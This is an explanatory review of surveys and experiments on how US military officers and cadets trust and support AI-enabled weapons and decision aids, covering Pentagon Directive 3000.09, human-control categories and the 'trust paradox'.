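# Surveys of US military officers and cadets on AI-enabled weapons and decision aids

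## Who was surveyed, and what trust, support and human control mean

Since 2023 a handful of researchers have surveyed US military officers and officer cadets about artificial intelligence (AI) in war. They have asked how much respondents trust AI-enabled weapons and software, whether they approve of using them and, in one case, what they do when an algorithm gives them advice. The answers matter because officers test, field and command these systems. Officers who distrust a machine may keep overriding it or delay an attack while people recheck its output, while those who trust it too much may carry out an attack based on its mistakes.

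The evidence is thin. Most of it comes from one investigator, Paul Lushenko, an Army lieutenant colonel who teaches at the US Army War College, and from fieldwork he did in October and November 2023. His fullest account of the officers' answers is *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). The main study by anyone else is an experiment on West Point cadets from May 2025, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe in *What is Human in Judgment?*

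### From cadet to war college

Most US officers train either at a service academy, such as the Army's Military Academy at West Point or the Naval Academy at Annapolis, or in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC). ROTC trains students at civilian universities while they earn their degrees, and it commissions more Army officers than West Point does. Officer candidate schools, which take people who already have a degree, supply most of the rest. On graduation, an Army cadet becomes a second lieutenant, the lowest officer rank, and typically leads a platoon of a few dozen soldiers.

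Promotion to major comes roughly ten years later. Around that point the services send officers to a staff college, where they learn to plan operations for large formations. Later still, officers who are mainly lieutenant colonels and colonels, or their naval equivalents, leave their jobs for about a year to study strategy at a war college. Lushenko's sample consists mainly of field-grade officers, meaning majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels. Most of his respondents were between 36 and 55 years old.

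Lushenko surveyed war-college students mainly because the next generals and admirals will come largely from among them, though most students will never reach those ranks. He adds that even when politicians and senior military leaders order the military to adopt AI, officers at this level have some latitude over how to develop it, train with it and fit it into units.

Lushenko also calls these officers a hard test for his hypotheses, since older members of a conservative institution may be inclined to distrust new technology. That reasoning supports a finding that officers trust AI under certain conditions. But elsewhere he sums up the same survey as showing that officers are skeptical, and a group that may already be inclined to distrust AI is an easy test of that claim.

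Cadets are the most junior group surveyed. They have little or no operational experience, but they will be the lieutenants who use these systems first. The lieutenants and captains already serving in combat units rank between the cadets and the senior officers and belong to neither group.

### Trust and support

In these surveys, trust means the belief that a technology will reliably perform as expected, whether or not that belief is justified. Lushenko goes a little further and defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one perceives it as reliable, a definition he takes from behavioral economics. But his survey measured a stated attitude, not a decision to use anything. Respondents read a description of a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against a peer adversary, meaning a country of comparable military strength, and then rated their trust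 from one ("strong distrust") to five ("strong trust").

For the analysis, Lushenko converted the five-point scale to a zero-to-one scale by subtracting one from each rating and dividing by four. A three, the midpoint, becomes 0.5, and a four becomes 0.75. An average of 0.6 in his results therefore means mild trust, not that 60 percent of officers trust the technology.

Lushenko also says that trust, as he uses the term, concerns expected performance and vulnerability, not whether using the technology is legitimate or right. Officers probably did not keep the two apart. The scenarios told them how many civilians died and which laws applied, and one officer explained a low rating by citing distrust of "fielding any system" that killed a thousand or more civilians to save at most two soldiers. Since a perfectly reliable weapon could still cause those deaths, the officer seems to have been judging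 whether the military should use it.

That second question measures what researchers call support, or approval of adopting or using a technology. It needs a separate questionnaire item because an officer might doubt that a drone will identify targets correctly and still want the Army to buy it, perhaps because China is buying something similar. Researchers use the term "trust paradox" for cases where people support the use of an AI technology more than they trust it. Lushenko asked for both ratings in another experiment at the war colleges, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The experiment in *AI, trust, and the war room* measured trust as its only outcome.

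Kahn and colleagues took a different route with the West Point cadets and looked at behavior. Cadets identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. This lets the researchers ask whether trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the system is. A rating of four out of five cannot show that on its own, since four may be too high for one system and too low for another. (Lushenko lists "calibrated trust" as another name for his own concept, which is confusing, because nothing in a one-to-five rating checks the officer's belief against the machine's record.)

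### Human in, on and off the loop

Discussions of military AI usually describe human control by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system finds a target, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine can act by itself while a person supervises and can step in. With a human off the loop, or out of it, nobody takes part in individual actions. Lushenko's war-college survey also includes a middle setting, mixed-initiative autonomy, in which human and machine share control.

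These labels depend on how much of an engagement the loop covers. An essay in Providence, a magazine on religion and foreign policy, uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot picks out an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The human is out of the loop if it covers only the missile's flight, but in the loop if it covers the whole engagement, including the decision to fire.

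Specialists disagree over newer systems too. Lushenko cites the Air Force's Loyal Wingman, a drone meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, as an example of a system with the human off the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that the Air Force's current aircraft of this type fly largely by themselves, but that a human pilot still oversees any use of force. A fighter pilot and a logistics officer answering the same survey may likewise have understood "human oversight" differently.

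### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, the US policy on such weapons, in November 2012. Survey respondents would have known the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on January 25 of that year. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which are roughly today's precision-guided munitions.

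The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require or mention a "human in the loop," although officials often reassure audiences that the Pentagon always keeps one. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for the 2023 edition, says the omission was deliberate. In his account, human judgment means that an informed and accountable person decides to use force before the weapon goes into action, not that someone approves each shot.

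Horowitz's clearest example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly. When more missiles are coming in than a person can track, the sailor switches it to an automatic mode, and it fires at them without further approval. Horowitz counts both the commander's authorization and the sailor's switch to automatic mode as human judgment. Critics object that the directive gives no fixed definition of "appropriate," so much depends on the officials who apply it.

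Those officials are the undersecretary of defense for policy, the undersecretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Non-lethal systems and those that defend bases or ships, like the Phalanx, do not need this review. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that all weapons in the directive's scope must still pass testing, and that the people who authorize or operate them remain bound by the law of war and the rules of engagement.

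The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon outright or restrict research or prototyping. US policy promises a human in the loop in one area, nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review makes this commitment for actions critical to a president's decision to start or end their use.

As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the directive's latest update. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered a new update in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days and required a review every year after that. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle.

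A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, warning that a rushed rewrite could weaken testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people still could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met its September deadline, but this makes little difference to interpreting the surveys, which all took place under the 2023 edition.

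### Weapons and decision aids

An autonomous weapon selects a target and strikes it. A decision aid recommends or ranks options, such as possible targets, and a person accepts or rejects them. The Pentagon's best-known decision aid, the Maven Smart System, combines computer vision, other machine learning and data from many sources to help staff identify targets, but it does not fire weapons.

A decision aid can still change the pace of a war. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, say that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with twenty people, where the Iraq cell had needed more than two thousand. They also cite reporting that US Central Command used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. According to that reporting, information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in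 minutes, which helped the United States strike thousands of targets in a short time. In this account, a person still made the decisions, but that doesn't show how much thought each one got. Some of the scholars whom Kahn and colleagues cite fear that operators will gradually become passive recipients of the software's output.

Lawmakers have begun to question whether the rules should treat the two kinds of system so differently. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS goes further, proposing to treat the whole chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system.

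The West Point experiment is plainly about a decision aid, but Lushenko's war-college experiment is harder to classify. *AI, trust, and the war room* presents the results as trust in AI for strategic-level decision-making, such as advice a president or senior commander might use in a crisis. Yet the scenario describes a technology that Army forces use in a war, on a ground, air or space platform, for purposes that include strikes. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, Lushenko describes the October 2023 survey as being about trust in machines "on the battlefield," which fits the scenario better. He argues that officers probably weigh similar things at every level of war. That may be true, but the experiment did not test it, because it did not vary the level.

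### How the studies work

All of these studies are survey experiments, which randomly assign the version of a scenario each person reads. In an ordinary poll, officers who trust AI may differ from those who don't in age, job, combat experience and other ways, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Random assignment spreads these differences roughly evenly across the versions. If scenarios with a supervised machine get higher ratings than scenarios with an unsupervised one, supervision is the likely cause.

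The war-college officers are a convenience sample, meaning that Lushenko surveyed people he could reach rather than drawing names at random from the officer corps. He writes in his Modern War Institute article that they do not represent the US military, or even the Army and Navy. The journal article calls them representative of senior officers at the two colleges. The first description is safer. Even a random sample of a hundred people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way on a yes-or-no question.

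Lushenko had each officer in his small group rate nine scenarios, so nearly 100 people gave more than 800 ratings. The extra ratings help in comparing scenarios, but they don't make the group any broader. Ratings from the same officer also tend to be similar, which Lushenko's analysis takes into account.

The West Point sample was drawn from a more clearly defined group. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets to ask for volunteers, and 236 of them (44.6 percent) completed the survey in return for a small amount of course credit. Because every cadet takes the course, Kahn and colleagues call the group a representative cross-section of the academy. That description fits the cadets who were invited, but not necessarily those who finished, who may have been more interested in the subject or the credit.

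| Fieldwork | Institution | Respondents | Design | Question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 (Lushenko) | US Army and Naval War Colleges | Nearly 100 officers; over 800 ratings | Conjoint experiment, which varies many features at once: nine scenarios each, nine features | How much do you trust this technology, from one to five? |
| October 2023 (Lushenko, in the *Bulletin*) | US Army and Naval War Colleges | Officers studying at the two colleges | Four scenarios: tactical or strategic use, human or machine control | Do you trust this AI? Separately, do you support its use? |
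| November 2023 (Lushenko, for the Modern War Institute) | ROTC programs across the United States | Nearly 500 cadets; over 4,000 ratings | Extension of the war-college conjoint experiment | How much do you trust this technology? |
| May 2025 (Kahn and colleagues) | US Military Academy, West Point | 236 cadets, compared with 702 members of the public in nine countries | Target identification, then advice from an algorithm or a human analyst | What is the target, and do you want to change your answer? |

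Some related studies are older or cover foreign forces. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald reported in 2017 on US troops who coordinate air strikes from the ground, but they asked about crewed and uncrewed aircraft, not AI. Other researchers have surveyed British officers and Australian and South Korean soldiers. Lushenko describes the Australian and South Korean studies as more descriptive than experimental, which makes it hard to say what caused the attitudes they found.

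Lushenko's journal article came out in January 2026, but the officers answered in October 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for less than a year. Their ratings concern AI as they knew or imagined it at the time. Since then, the United States has reportedly used Maven at scale in a war. The Pentagon has also clashed publicly with the AI company Anthropic, which refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. Officers at the same colleges might now be more or less trusting.

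## Trust in tactical and strategic AI under human or machine control

The conjoint experiment did not settle whether officers trust AI differently at different levels of war. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) examines this question with a separate survey of students at the same two war colleges in October 2023. Lushenko varied whether the AI was used for tactical or strategic decisions and whether a human or a machine was in control. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) published his results that November under the headline *AI and the future of warfare*.

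Lushenko reported that officers trusted AI least when it was used for strategy under machine control. He also concluded that officers "consistently prefer human control" of AI. His numbers are fair evidence that officers distrust AI used this way, but much weaker evidence of a general preference for human control.

### Four types of warfare

Tactical decisions concern the fighting, such as which target to hit or where to send a patrol, while strategic decisions concern how to win the war as a whole. In making strategic decisions, leaders match their aims with a way of fighting and with the troops, money and equipment they have.

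Lushenko calls the other factor oversight. Under human oversight, people make the important decisions. His example is the MQ-9 Reaper, a drone that can fly on autopilot and adjust its altitude to the terrain and weather, but whose crew decides what to attack. Under machine oversight, people have little or no say, even over targets. Combining the two factors gives four types of warfare.

| | Tactical decisions | Strategic decisions |
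|---|---|---|
| Human control | Centaur | Mosaic |
| Machine control | Minotaur | Singleton |

Defense analyst Paul Scharre introduced the term "centaur warfighting" for teams in which people direct machines. The name refers to the centaur of Greek myth, which has a human head and torso on a horse's body. One of Scharre's examples is C-RAM, a radar-guided Gatling gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. The gun can find and engage a target by itself, but US doctrine requires an operator to authorize each engagement, which lowers the risk of hitting friendly forces.

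In minotaur warfare, named after the mythical creature with a bull's head and a human body, a machine directs people. An AI might choose the targets for an artillery battery while the crew hauls, loads and fires the guns. Lushenko also imagines AI control of foot patrols, groups of warships and formations of fighter jets.

In mosaic warfare, commanders use software to forecast the enemy's moves, compare strategies or plan supply lines across the Pacific, but stay in charge. Lushenko mentions MARS, a Pentagon system designed to forecast threats in real time. In singleton warfare, which he also calls "AI-general" warfare, a machine would run the strategy. No military had such a system when the officers took the survey, so they had to imagine one.

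Each officer read a randomly assigned scenario. In addition to the four groups in the table, a baseline group read a scenario that did not specify the level of decision or who was in control. All the officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it on separate scales from one to five.

Lushenko does not report how many officers took part. The number matters a lot because, unlike in the conjoint experiment, each officer's trust rating counts toward only one group. If the survey drew a similar number of people, nearly 100, each of the five groups had about twenty, and four officers answering one point lower would pull their group's average down by 0.2.

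### The argument for minotaurs

Two philosophers, Sparrow and Henschke, proposed the idea of the minotaur in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), published in the Army War College's journal. They argued that in much of future warfare AI will direct people, rather than people directing AI.

Sparrow and Henschke argue that AI is already good at many of the mental tasks in war, while robots are still bad at the physical ones. An AI can combine drone footage, satellite images and intercepted signals to identify enemy vehicles almost instantly, which may be more than human analysts can manage. Robots struggle to cross mud or snow, clear a building or load a gun. So in a team of humans and machines, it is often easier to replace the person giving directions than the person carrying them out. Sparrow and Henschke think people have overlooked this because the best-known military robots are aircraft,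 which meet few obstacles and don't have to pick anything up.

In Amazon's warehouses, software already decides what to ship and where to store goods to save time, so workers could not find an item without a handheld device to direct them. Long-haul truckers increasingly follow routes that an algorithm assigns, while sensors report on their driving.

As AI speeds up combat, commanders have less time to think and more reason to let software allocate targets. Sparrow and Henschke cite reports that Ukraine's military had begun to do so. An AI's advice can also become, in effect, an order. The US Army has been developing a mixed-reality headset for infantry and wanted its software to include target detection and a "digital battlefield assistant." Soldiers who ignore an assistant that draws on many sensors and is usually right put themselves and the rest of their squad at risk.

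People also tend to follow an automated system even when it is wrong (automation bias). Sparrow and Henschke therefore suspect that C-RAM and the Navy's Phalanx gun are already minotaurs, since an operator who almost never overrules the machine is only nominally in control. But Horowitz counts the Phalanx as an example of human judgment. They agree on how such guns work but disagree about how much a person must do to count as being in control.

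Scharre argues that centaurs, or teams of people and machines, will usually do better than either alone, because AI still copes badly with complex or unexpected situations and cannot make moral judgments. Sparrow and Henschke reply that some battles are simpler, because every enemy submarine, tank or fighter jet in a given area may be a legitimate target and existing AI can tell these from civilian objects. This is a good answer for a battle at sea but not for a fight in a town, where it is often hard to tell who is a combatant.

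Their prediction also depends on robotics continuing to lag behind AI. If robots become able to do the physical work, an army could send them instead of soldiers, and an AI would have fewer people to command.

Some officers may also have had a moral objection in mind when they gave their ratings. Putting a machine in command of people seems to treat them as tools, and a machine cannot justify its orders to the soldiers who may die carrying them out. Sparrow and Henschke take this objection seriously but point out that human commanders also send soldiers to their deaths, and that soldiers accept this when they enlist. They add that anyone who thinks it wrong for machines to tell people what to do will struggle to explain why machines may kill people. They weigh the objection against fewer friendly-fire deaths and a better chance of winning, but do not settle the question.

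Lushenko borrowed the minotaur from Sparrow and Henschke, but in Lushenko's version it makes only tactical decisions. Sparrow and Henschke's "ultimate minotaur" is a force of humans and robots under an AI general, which Lushenko classifies as singleton warfare. In a 2024 Army War College podcast with Lushenko and Sparrow, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Henschke said he expected the machines to make mostly strategic decisions, not decisions about whether to kill.

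Lushenko's category of machine oversight also mixes "killer robots," which attack without human supervision, with minotaur warfare, which he describes as machines controlling humans. An officer might trust an unsupervised drone to find and destroy a radar site but not trust software to send a platoon into a town. Lushenko does not print the wording of the scenarios, so it is unclear which arrangement the officers pictured.

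According to *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), the centaur image makes a machine look like an extension of the person using it and obscures how AI systems can act independently. If people trust an extension of themselves differently from a separate agent, a rating of three out of five for a centaur may not mean the same as a three for a minotaur.

### How far trust fell

Officers in Lushenko's survey generally distrusted AI-enabled weapons of every type. Compared with the baseline group, trust was 18.8 percent lower for singleton warfare and 10.5 percent lower for mosaic warfare. For centaur and minotaur warfare, he shows trust only in charts and gives no percentages in the text.

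It is unclear whether these percentages are relative changes or shares of the scale's full width, which is four points (from one to five). If the baseline group's average was three, relative changes would put trust at about 2.4 for singleton warfare and 2.7 for mosaic warfare, a difference of a quarter of a point. Shares of the scale would put the averages at about 2.2 and 2.6. Either way, the officers' trust in these technologies was less than one point below the baseline.

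Lushenko tested each decline in two ways. The first test compared a group's average rating with the baseline group's, and both declines were statistically significant. The second used the average marginal effect, which estimates how much a scenario changes the probability that officers give a certain answer. Only singleton warfare had a statistically significant effect on this measure, so its decline is clearly the better supported finding. It is hard to tell why the two tests gave different results for mosaic warfare, because the article does not specify which statistical model produced the estimates.

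Lushenko also emphasizes the difference between the two declines, since the singleton and mosaic scenarios differ in who controls the AI. But he reports no test of that difference. One decline being significant and the other not does not show that they differ, because two declines can be close in size and still fall on either side of the significance threshold.

A rough calculation suggests that the 8.3-percentage-point gap between the singleton and mosaic groups might not be statistically significant. If the groups were similar in size and in the spread of their answers, this comparison would be about as noisy as a comparison of either group with the baseline. The gap is smaller than the 10.5-point decline for mosaic warfare, which passed one test and failed the other, so it would probably do worse. For the gap to be significant at the usual five percent level, the mosaic decline would have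 to be about two and a half times its standard error, well above the threshold of about two.

In Lushenko's analysis, officers trusted military AI more if they thought the United States had a moral obligation to use it abroad, or if they thought other countries' adoption of AI forces the United States to keep up. More educated officers trusted it less. Lushenko suggests that moral beliefs may help officers overcome their distrust.

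The influence could easily run the other way, since an officer who already trusts a technology will find it easier to believe that the country should use it. Lushenko could randomly assign scenarios but not beliefs, so this part of the survey, like an ordinary poll, can't show whether beliefs affect trust or trust affects beliefs. The belief about keeping up with other countries is a good example, because randomly varying which other country had adopted the technology, including China and Russia, made no meaningful difference to trust in the conjoint experiment.

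### Human control or the level of decision

Officers' trust fell by 10.5 percent for mosaic warfare, even though people stay in charge in it. This was more than half the drop for singleton warfare. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that officers may have been reacting partly to the use of AI in strategy, whoever controls it, and not only to a loss of human control.

Trust in centaur warfare would be the most helpful figure here, because it would show whether the level of decision matters under human control. If officers trusted centaurs about as much as the baseline technology, then moving a human-controlled AI from tactical to strategic decisions lowered their trust. If trust in centaurs also fell by about ten percent, the level made little difference, and the decline in trust in mosaic warfare reflects something the two human-control scenarios had in common. Lushenko does not discuss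 this comparison.

His own remarks support both views. He writes that officers have "less distrust" of AI that aids decisions at higher levels under human oversight, which suggests that strategic use alone does not make them distrust it. Yet he sums up their attitudes with a line from the war scholar Kenneth Payne, that "warbots will make incredible combatants, but limited strategists." Payne's remark is about the tasks machines are given, not who supervises them.

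To show that officers *consistently* prefer human control, Lushenko would need to find that they trust AI more under human control at both the tactical and strategic levels. He discusses this comparison only for the strategic level, where he did not test it. He gives no trust result for the tactical comparison, between centaur (human-controlled) and minotaur (machine-controlled) warfare. On the separate question of support, officers favored minotaur warfare over every other type, which hardly suggests a consistent preference for human control.

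Other evidence fits his reading better. Lushenko later reported that officers in the conjoint experiment trusted fully autonomous systems least. But they trusted systems with shared human and machine control more than manually operated ones. They seem to want a person involved, but not to have that person do everything.

Treating control and level as separate may also be a mistake. Sparrow and Henschke concede that their contrast between centaurs and minotaurs is overdrawn, and that which label applies depends on where one draws the boundary around a team. An AI that leads a squad is in charge of the soldiers, but a human officer may command the AI. The higher an AI is in the chain of command, the fewer people are above it. If an AI ran the whole war, perhaps only the civilian leadership would be above it, setting the aims.

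A machine that controls strategy leaves humans in control of less than a machine that controls a patrol does. Officers who care only about human control would trust singleton warfare least, and so would officers who care only about keeping AI out of strategy. The large drop in trust for singleton warfare therefore does not distinguish the two groups.

Sparrow expects machines to direct soldiers but has doubts about strategic AI. In his conversation with Lushenko and colleagues, he said an order such as "win this war" was the wrong level of decision to hand over to a machine.

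A simpler explanation is familiarity. Many of these officers had deployed to combat and made decisions about drones, so they could draw on some experience when rating a tactical system, but nobody had seen an AI plan a war. If trust means expecting a machine to perform reliably, a low rating for an untried one is reasonable, and it might rise after officers used one in exercises.

The war colleges have since tried small versions of this. On a podcast with colleagues, Lushenko described an exercise in which one group of students planned without AI, another used it to check for things they had missed, and another used it from the start to draft a policy. He concluded that people need experience of their own to recognize bad output. He gave no measurements, but the exercise shows that control over strategic AI comes in degrees. Using the software to write the first draft and using it only as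 a check would both count as mosaic warfare.

The experiment allows more comparisons than Lushenko published. Leaving out the baseline group, he could compare all the officers who read about human control with all those who read about machine control, and do the same for the tactical and strategic scenarios. If the groups were equal in size, each comparison would use four-fifths of the officers, while comparing one group with the baseline uses two-fifths. He could also test whether machine control reduces trust more in strategic scenarios than in tactical ones. He and Sparrow later surveyed cadets about the same four types, and in his 2026 article Lushenko still listed the effects of decision level and oversight among the questions that need more research.

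## Why officers support weapons they say they do not trust

People often use technology they have doubts about. Many, for example, worry about how social media companies handle their data but still use the apps heavily. In *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) asked whether the US public has a similar attitude to AI, a possibility they called the AI "trust paradox." Lushenko, who co-wrote the paper, looked for the same pattern among officers a year later.

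The researchers surveyed 1,008 US adults in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. Each person read several short descriptions of an AI technology. The descriptions randomly combined one of five uses (driverless cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance or social media moderation) with a degree of autonomy, a level of accuracy and a regulator, which makes 135 possible combinations. After each one, people rated from one to five whether they supported using AI in this way and whether they trusted it. (The article gives the number of descriptions per person as four, but its total of 5,040 works out at five.)

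Support was higher than trust for every description. The gap was statistically significant but small, at about 0.05 on a scale from zero to one, or a fifth of a point on the original five-point scale. The gap would be that size if one person in five rated support a point higher than trust and everyone else rated the two equally.

Kreps and colleagues emphasize police surveillance, where the gap was largest, at 0.059. The smallest gap was 0.045, for social media moderation, and they don't report testing whether the two differ. The gap also varied little with autonomy. It was 0.049 for fully autonomous systems and 0.052 for systems that a person operates without any help from the machine. If people supported AI despite distrusting machines, one would expect the gap to be wider for fully autonomous systems.

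The public was also close to neutral on both trust and support, so saying that they supported technologies they did not trust overstates the result. On a scale with a midpoint of 3, the estimates imply that a car system under full human control, with the lowest accuracy in the survey (85 percent), would average about 3.1 for trust and 3.3 for support. With full autonomy, the averages would be about 3.0 and 3.1. Raising accuracy from 85 to 99 percent increased both ratings by nearly 0.4 points, which is larger than the gap between trust and support.

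### Four beliefs about AI

The researchers then ran a second experiment on the same people to find out why someone might support AI without trusting it. A control group read only that advances in AI had led to new technologies. Each of six other groups read about armed drones, driverless cars or social media moderation, with AI either assisting human judgment or replacing it. Everyone rated their support and trust, then said how far they agreed with statements about AI.

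Four of these beliefs turned out to matter:

- Other people are using the technology, so not using it means missing out.
- Safeguards may be inadequate today, but they will improve.
- The technology carries risks, but its benefits are greater.
- AI is an efficient substitute for people doing the same task.

The researchers had also expected transparency about how the technology works to matter, but it had no significant effect.

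The group that read about AI replacing human judgment in social media moderation gave the lowest ratings. Its support was 18.5 percent lower than the control group's, and its trust was 18.7 percent lower. Its members were also less likely to hold each of the four beliefs. The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, and concluded from this group's results that the weaker beliefs helped explain the lower ratings.

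That may explain why people dislike AI moderation, but it does not explain why support exceeds trust. Support and trust fell by almost the same amount, and the mediation results for the two were nearly identical. A belief that raises both ratings equally does not change the gap between them. The researchers introduce the second experiment as a way to explain why people use AI they do not trust, but they acknowledge that it does not directly study this paradox.

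The results differed again for armed drones, the closest of the three examples to the officers' survey. Compared with the control group, support for drones fell *more* than trust did. People also rated drones higher when AI replaced human judgment than when AI assisted it. Kreps and colleagues suggest that people may not know that a human still has to authorize drone strikes, or may be more open to autonomous drones than most scholars think.

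### The gap among officers

Lushenko (2023) measured officers' trust and support in a four-scenario experiment at the war colleges. Support was highest for minotaur warfare, in which a machine controls tactical decisions, at about 6.5 percent above the baseline group. Officers who read this scenario supported the technology significantly more than they trusted it. This result, like the public's ratings of drones, is hard to reconcile with the view that people always want a human in charge. Officers who have made decisions about drones in combat presumably know who authorizes the strikes.

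Support for singleton warfare, in which a machine controls strategy, was however 18.3 percent below the baseline, almost matching the 18.8 percent drop in trust. So officers do not back military AI regardless of what they think of it. Lushenko writes that the paradox relates mostly to minotaur warfare, but he concludes more broadly that officers support AI "at various levels and degrees of oversight" without trusting it. He also says that both trust and support were far lower than the hype about military AI suggested.

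A 6.5 percent rise is small, about 0.2 points if the baseline group averaged three. Four or five officers answering one point higher could have produced it. He reports that the gap between support and trust was statistically significant, but does not say whether the rise was.

The gap between officers' support and their trust is the more reliable of the two findings because every officer answered both questions. A comparison between groups can be misleading if one group happens to include more AI enthusiasts, but comparing each officer's two answers avoids that problem.

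But to show that the gap between support and trust is particular to minotaur warfare, it would have to be larger in the minotaur group than in the other groups, including the baseline, and Lushenko reports no test of this. Officers in every group may have rated support a little higher than trust, as the public did. The matching drops for singleton warfare don't rule this out, because equal drops would leave any gap in the baseline ratings unchanged.

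### What could explain the gap

Lushenko offers several explanations. He asked officers about some of the beliefs involved, but inferred other explanations from the ratings.

| Explanation | Basis | Reported link |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries' adoption of AI forces the United States to adopt it too | Measured | Higher trust |
| The United States has a moral duty to use military AI abroad | Measured | Higher trust and higher support |
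| Military force is necessary to keep global order | Measured | Higher support |
| AI will speed up attacks | Inferred | None |
| Officers feel obliged to back what their leaders promote | Inferred | None |

The arms-race belief looks like a military version of the fear of missing out. It could explain the gap between support and trust if it raised support more than trust, but Lushenko reports only that officers who held it trusted AI more. Higher trust would narrow the gap unless support rose at least as much. In the separate conjoint experiment, telling officers which other country had adopted a technology did not change their trust, but that experiment did not measure support.

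Belief in a moral duty has a similar problem, because officers who held it reported both more trust and more support. Lushenko suggests they may have had humanitarian aid and disaster relief in mind. That might make an officer more favorable to AI in general, but it is an odd reason to prefer minotaur warfare, which is about combat.

The belief that force keeps global order is a more promising explanation, since Lushenko links it only to support, though he doesn't say whether it had any link with trust. Officers who hold this belief might favor most new weapons, even ones they expect to be unreliable at first.

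None of these beliefs can explain on its own why the gap would be larger for minotaur warfare, since random assignment should have spread them evenly across the groups. But a belief could matter more in one scenario than another. For example, officers worried about an arms race might care most about the speed of tactical decisions. Lushenko could check this by comparing the gap among officers who hold a belief with the gap among those who don't, in each scenario. However, with perhaps twenty officers in a group, each side of the comparison would have only about ten people.

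The scenarios do differ in how much speed matters. Senior military leaders think shortening the time between finding a target and hitting it is the key to defeating a near-peer adversary. Lushenko suggests that officers expect AI to do this, leaving the enemy less time and room to maneuver. A machine that assigns targets to artillery crews could save important minutes, but few commanders need a new strategy for the whole war that quickly. This fits the high support for minotaur warfare and the low support for singleton warfare. But Lushenko does not report asking officers how much time they expected AI to save, or whether that affected their answers.

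### Pressure from above

Lushenko also infers that military culture plays a part. In the 2023 article, he wrote that officers "may feel obliged" to embrace forms of warfare that go against their own preferences, especially minotaur warfare, which he calls the basis of emerging Army and Navy concepts. He was more definite in May 2024, when he said on the Army War College podcast with colleagues that senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust." He attributed this to military leaders describing AI as game-changing and necessary to stay deadlier than an adversary.

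Officers may well support these weapons because their leaders do. They spend decades in an organization that rewards them for carrying out decisions they may privately doubt, and a lieutenant colonel who hopes for promotion has reason not to dismiss a program the generals favor. In his 2026 article, Lushenko argues that leaders set norms that influence whether their subordinates adopt AI. One officer in the conjoint survey wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but added that AI was "a big part of our future." That comment may reflect the generals' influence or just the officer's own view of where technology is going.

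The pattern of support fits this explanation only in part. If the services are planning for minotaur warfare, high support for it makes sense. But Pentagon officials also regularly promise to keep humans in control, and most AI-enabled weapons already work that way. Officers who had absorbed that message might be expected to support centaur warfare, in which humans control tactical decisions, at least as much as minotaur warfare, but they supported it less.

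Social pressure might inflate officers' trust ratings as well as their support ratings. The 2026 article suggests that trust in AI may itself be partly performative, meaning that people express it because others around them do. Pressure would then create a gap between the two ratings only if officers felt more of it when answering the question about support, perhaps because a general can order them to adopt a machine but not to believe that it works.

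Researchers could test this directly by telling a random half of the officers that their service's top general had endorsed the technology, then checking whether support rose while trust stayed the same. They could also survey the same people as cadets, captains and colonels, although the technology would change a great deal in the meantime. Lushenko's survey collected one set of answers in one month of 2023, so it cannot show how two decades in the military affected anyone's opinions.

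### Whether it is a paradox

Officers can rationally support a tool they expect to fail fairly often, because support depends partly on how the tool compares with whatever they would use instead, while trust is a judgment about the tool itself. Suppose a ship's crew can stop six out of ten missiles in a heavy attack, and an automatic system can stop eight. A captain might rate the system two out of five for trust, since two missiles still get through, and five out of five for support, since the crew would stop fewer without it.

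Kreps and colleagues come close to saying this. Two of their explanations are that people weigh a technology's benefits against its risks and that they see no efficient alternative, which are both ordinary reasons to use something imperfect. *Beyond the machine*, a later study of public trust in AI, likewise describes the paradox as a tension between people's calculation of risks and benefits and their underlying reservations. Neither Kreps and colleagues nor Lushenko reports asking respondents how much they trusted the people the AI would assist or replace, so it is hard to tell whether a low trust rating means that respondents consider a machine worse than a person.

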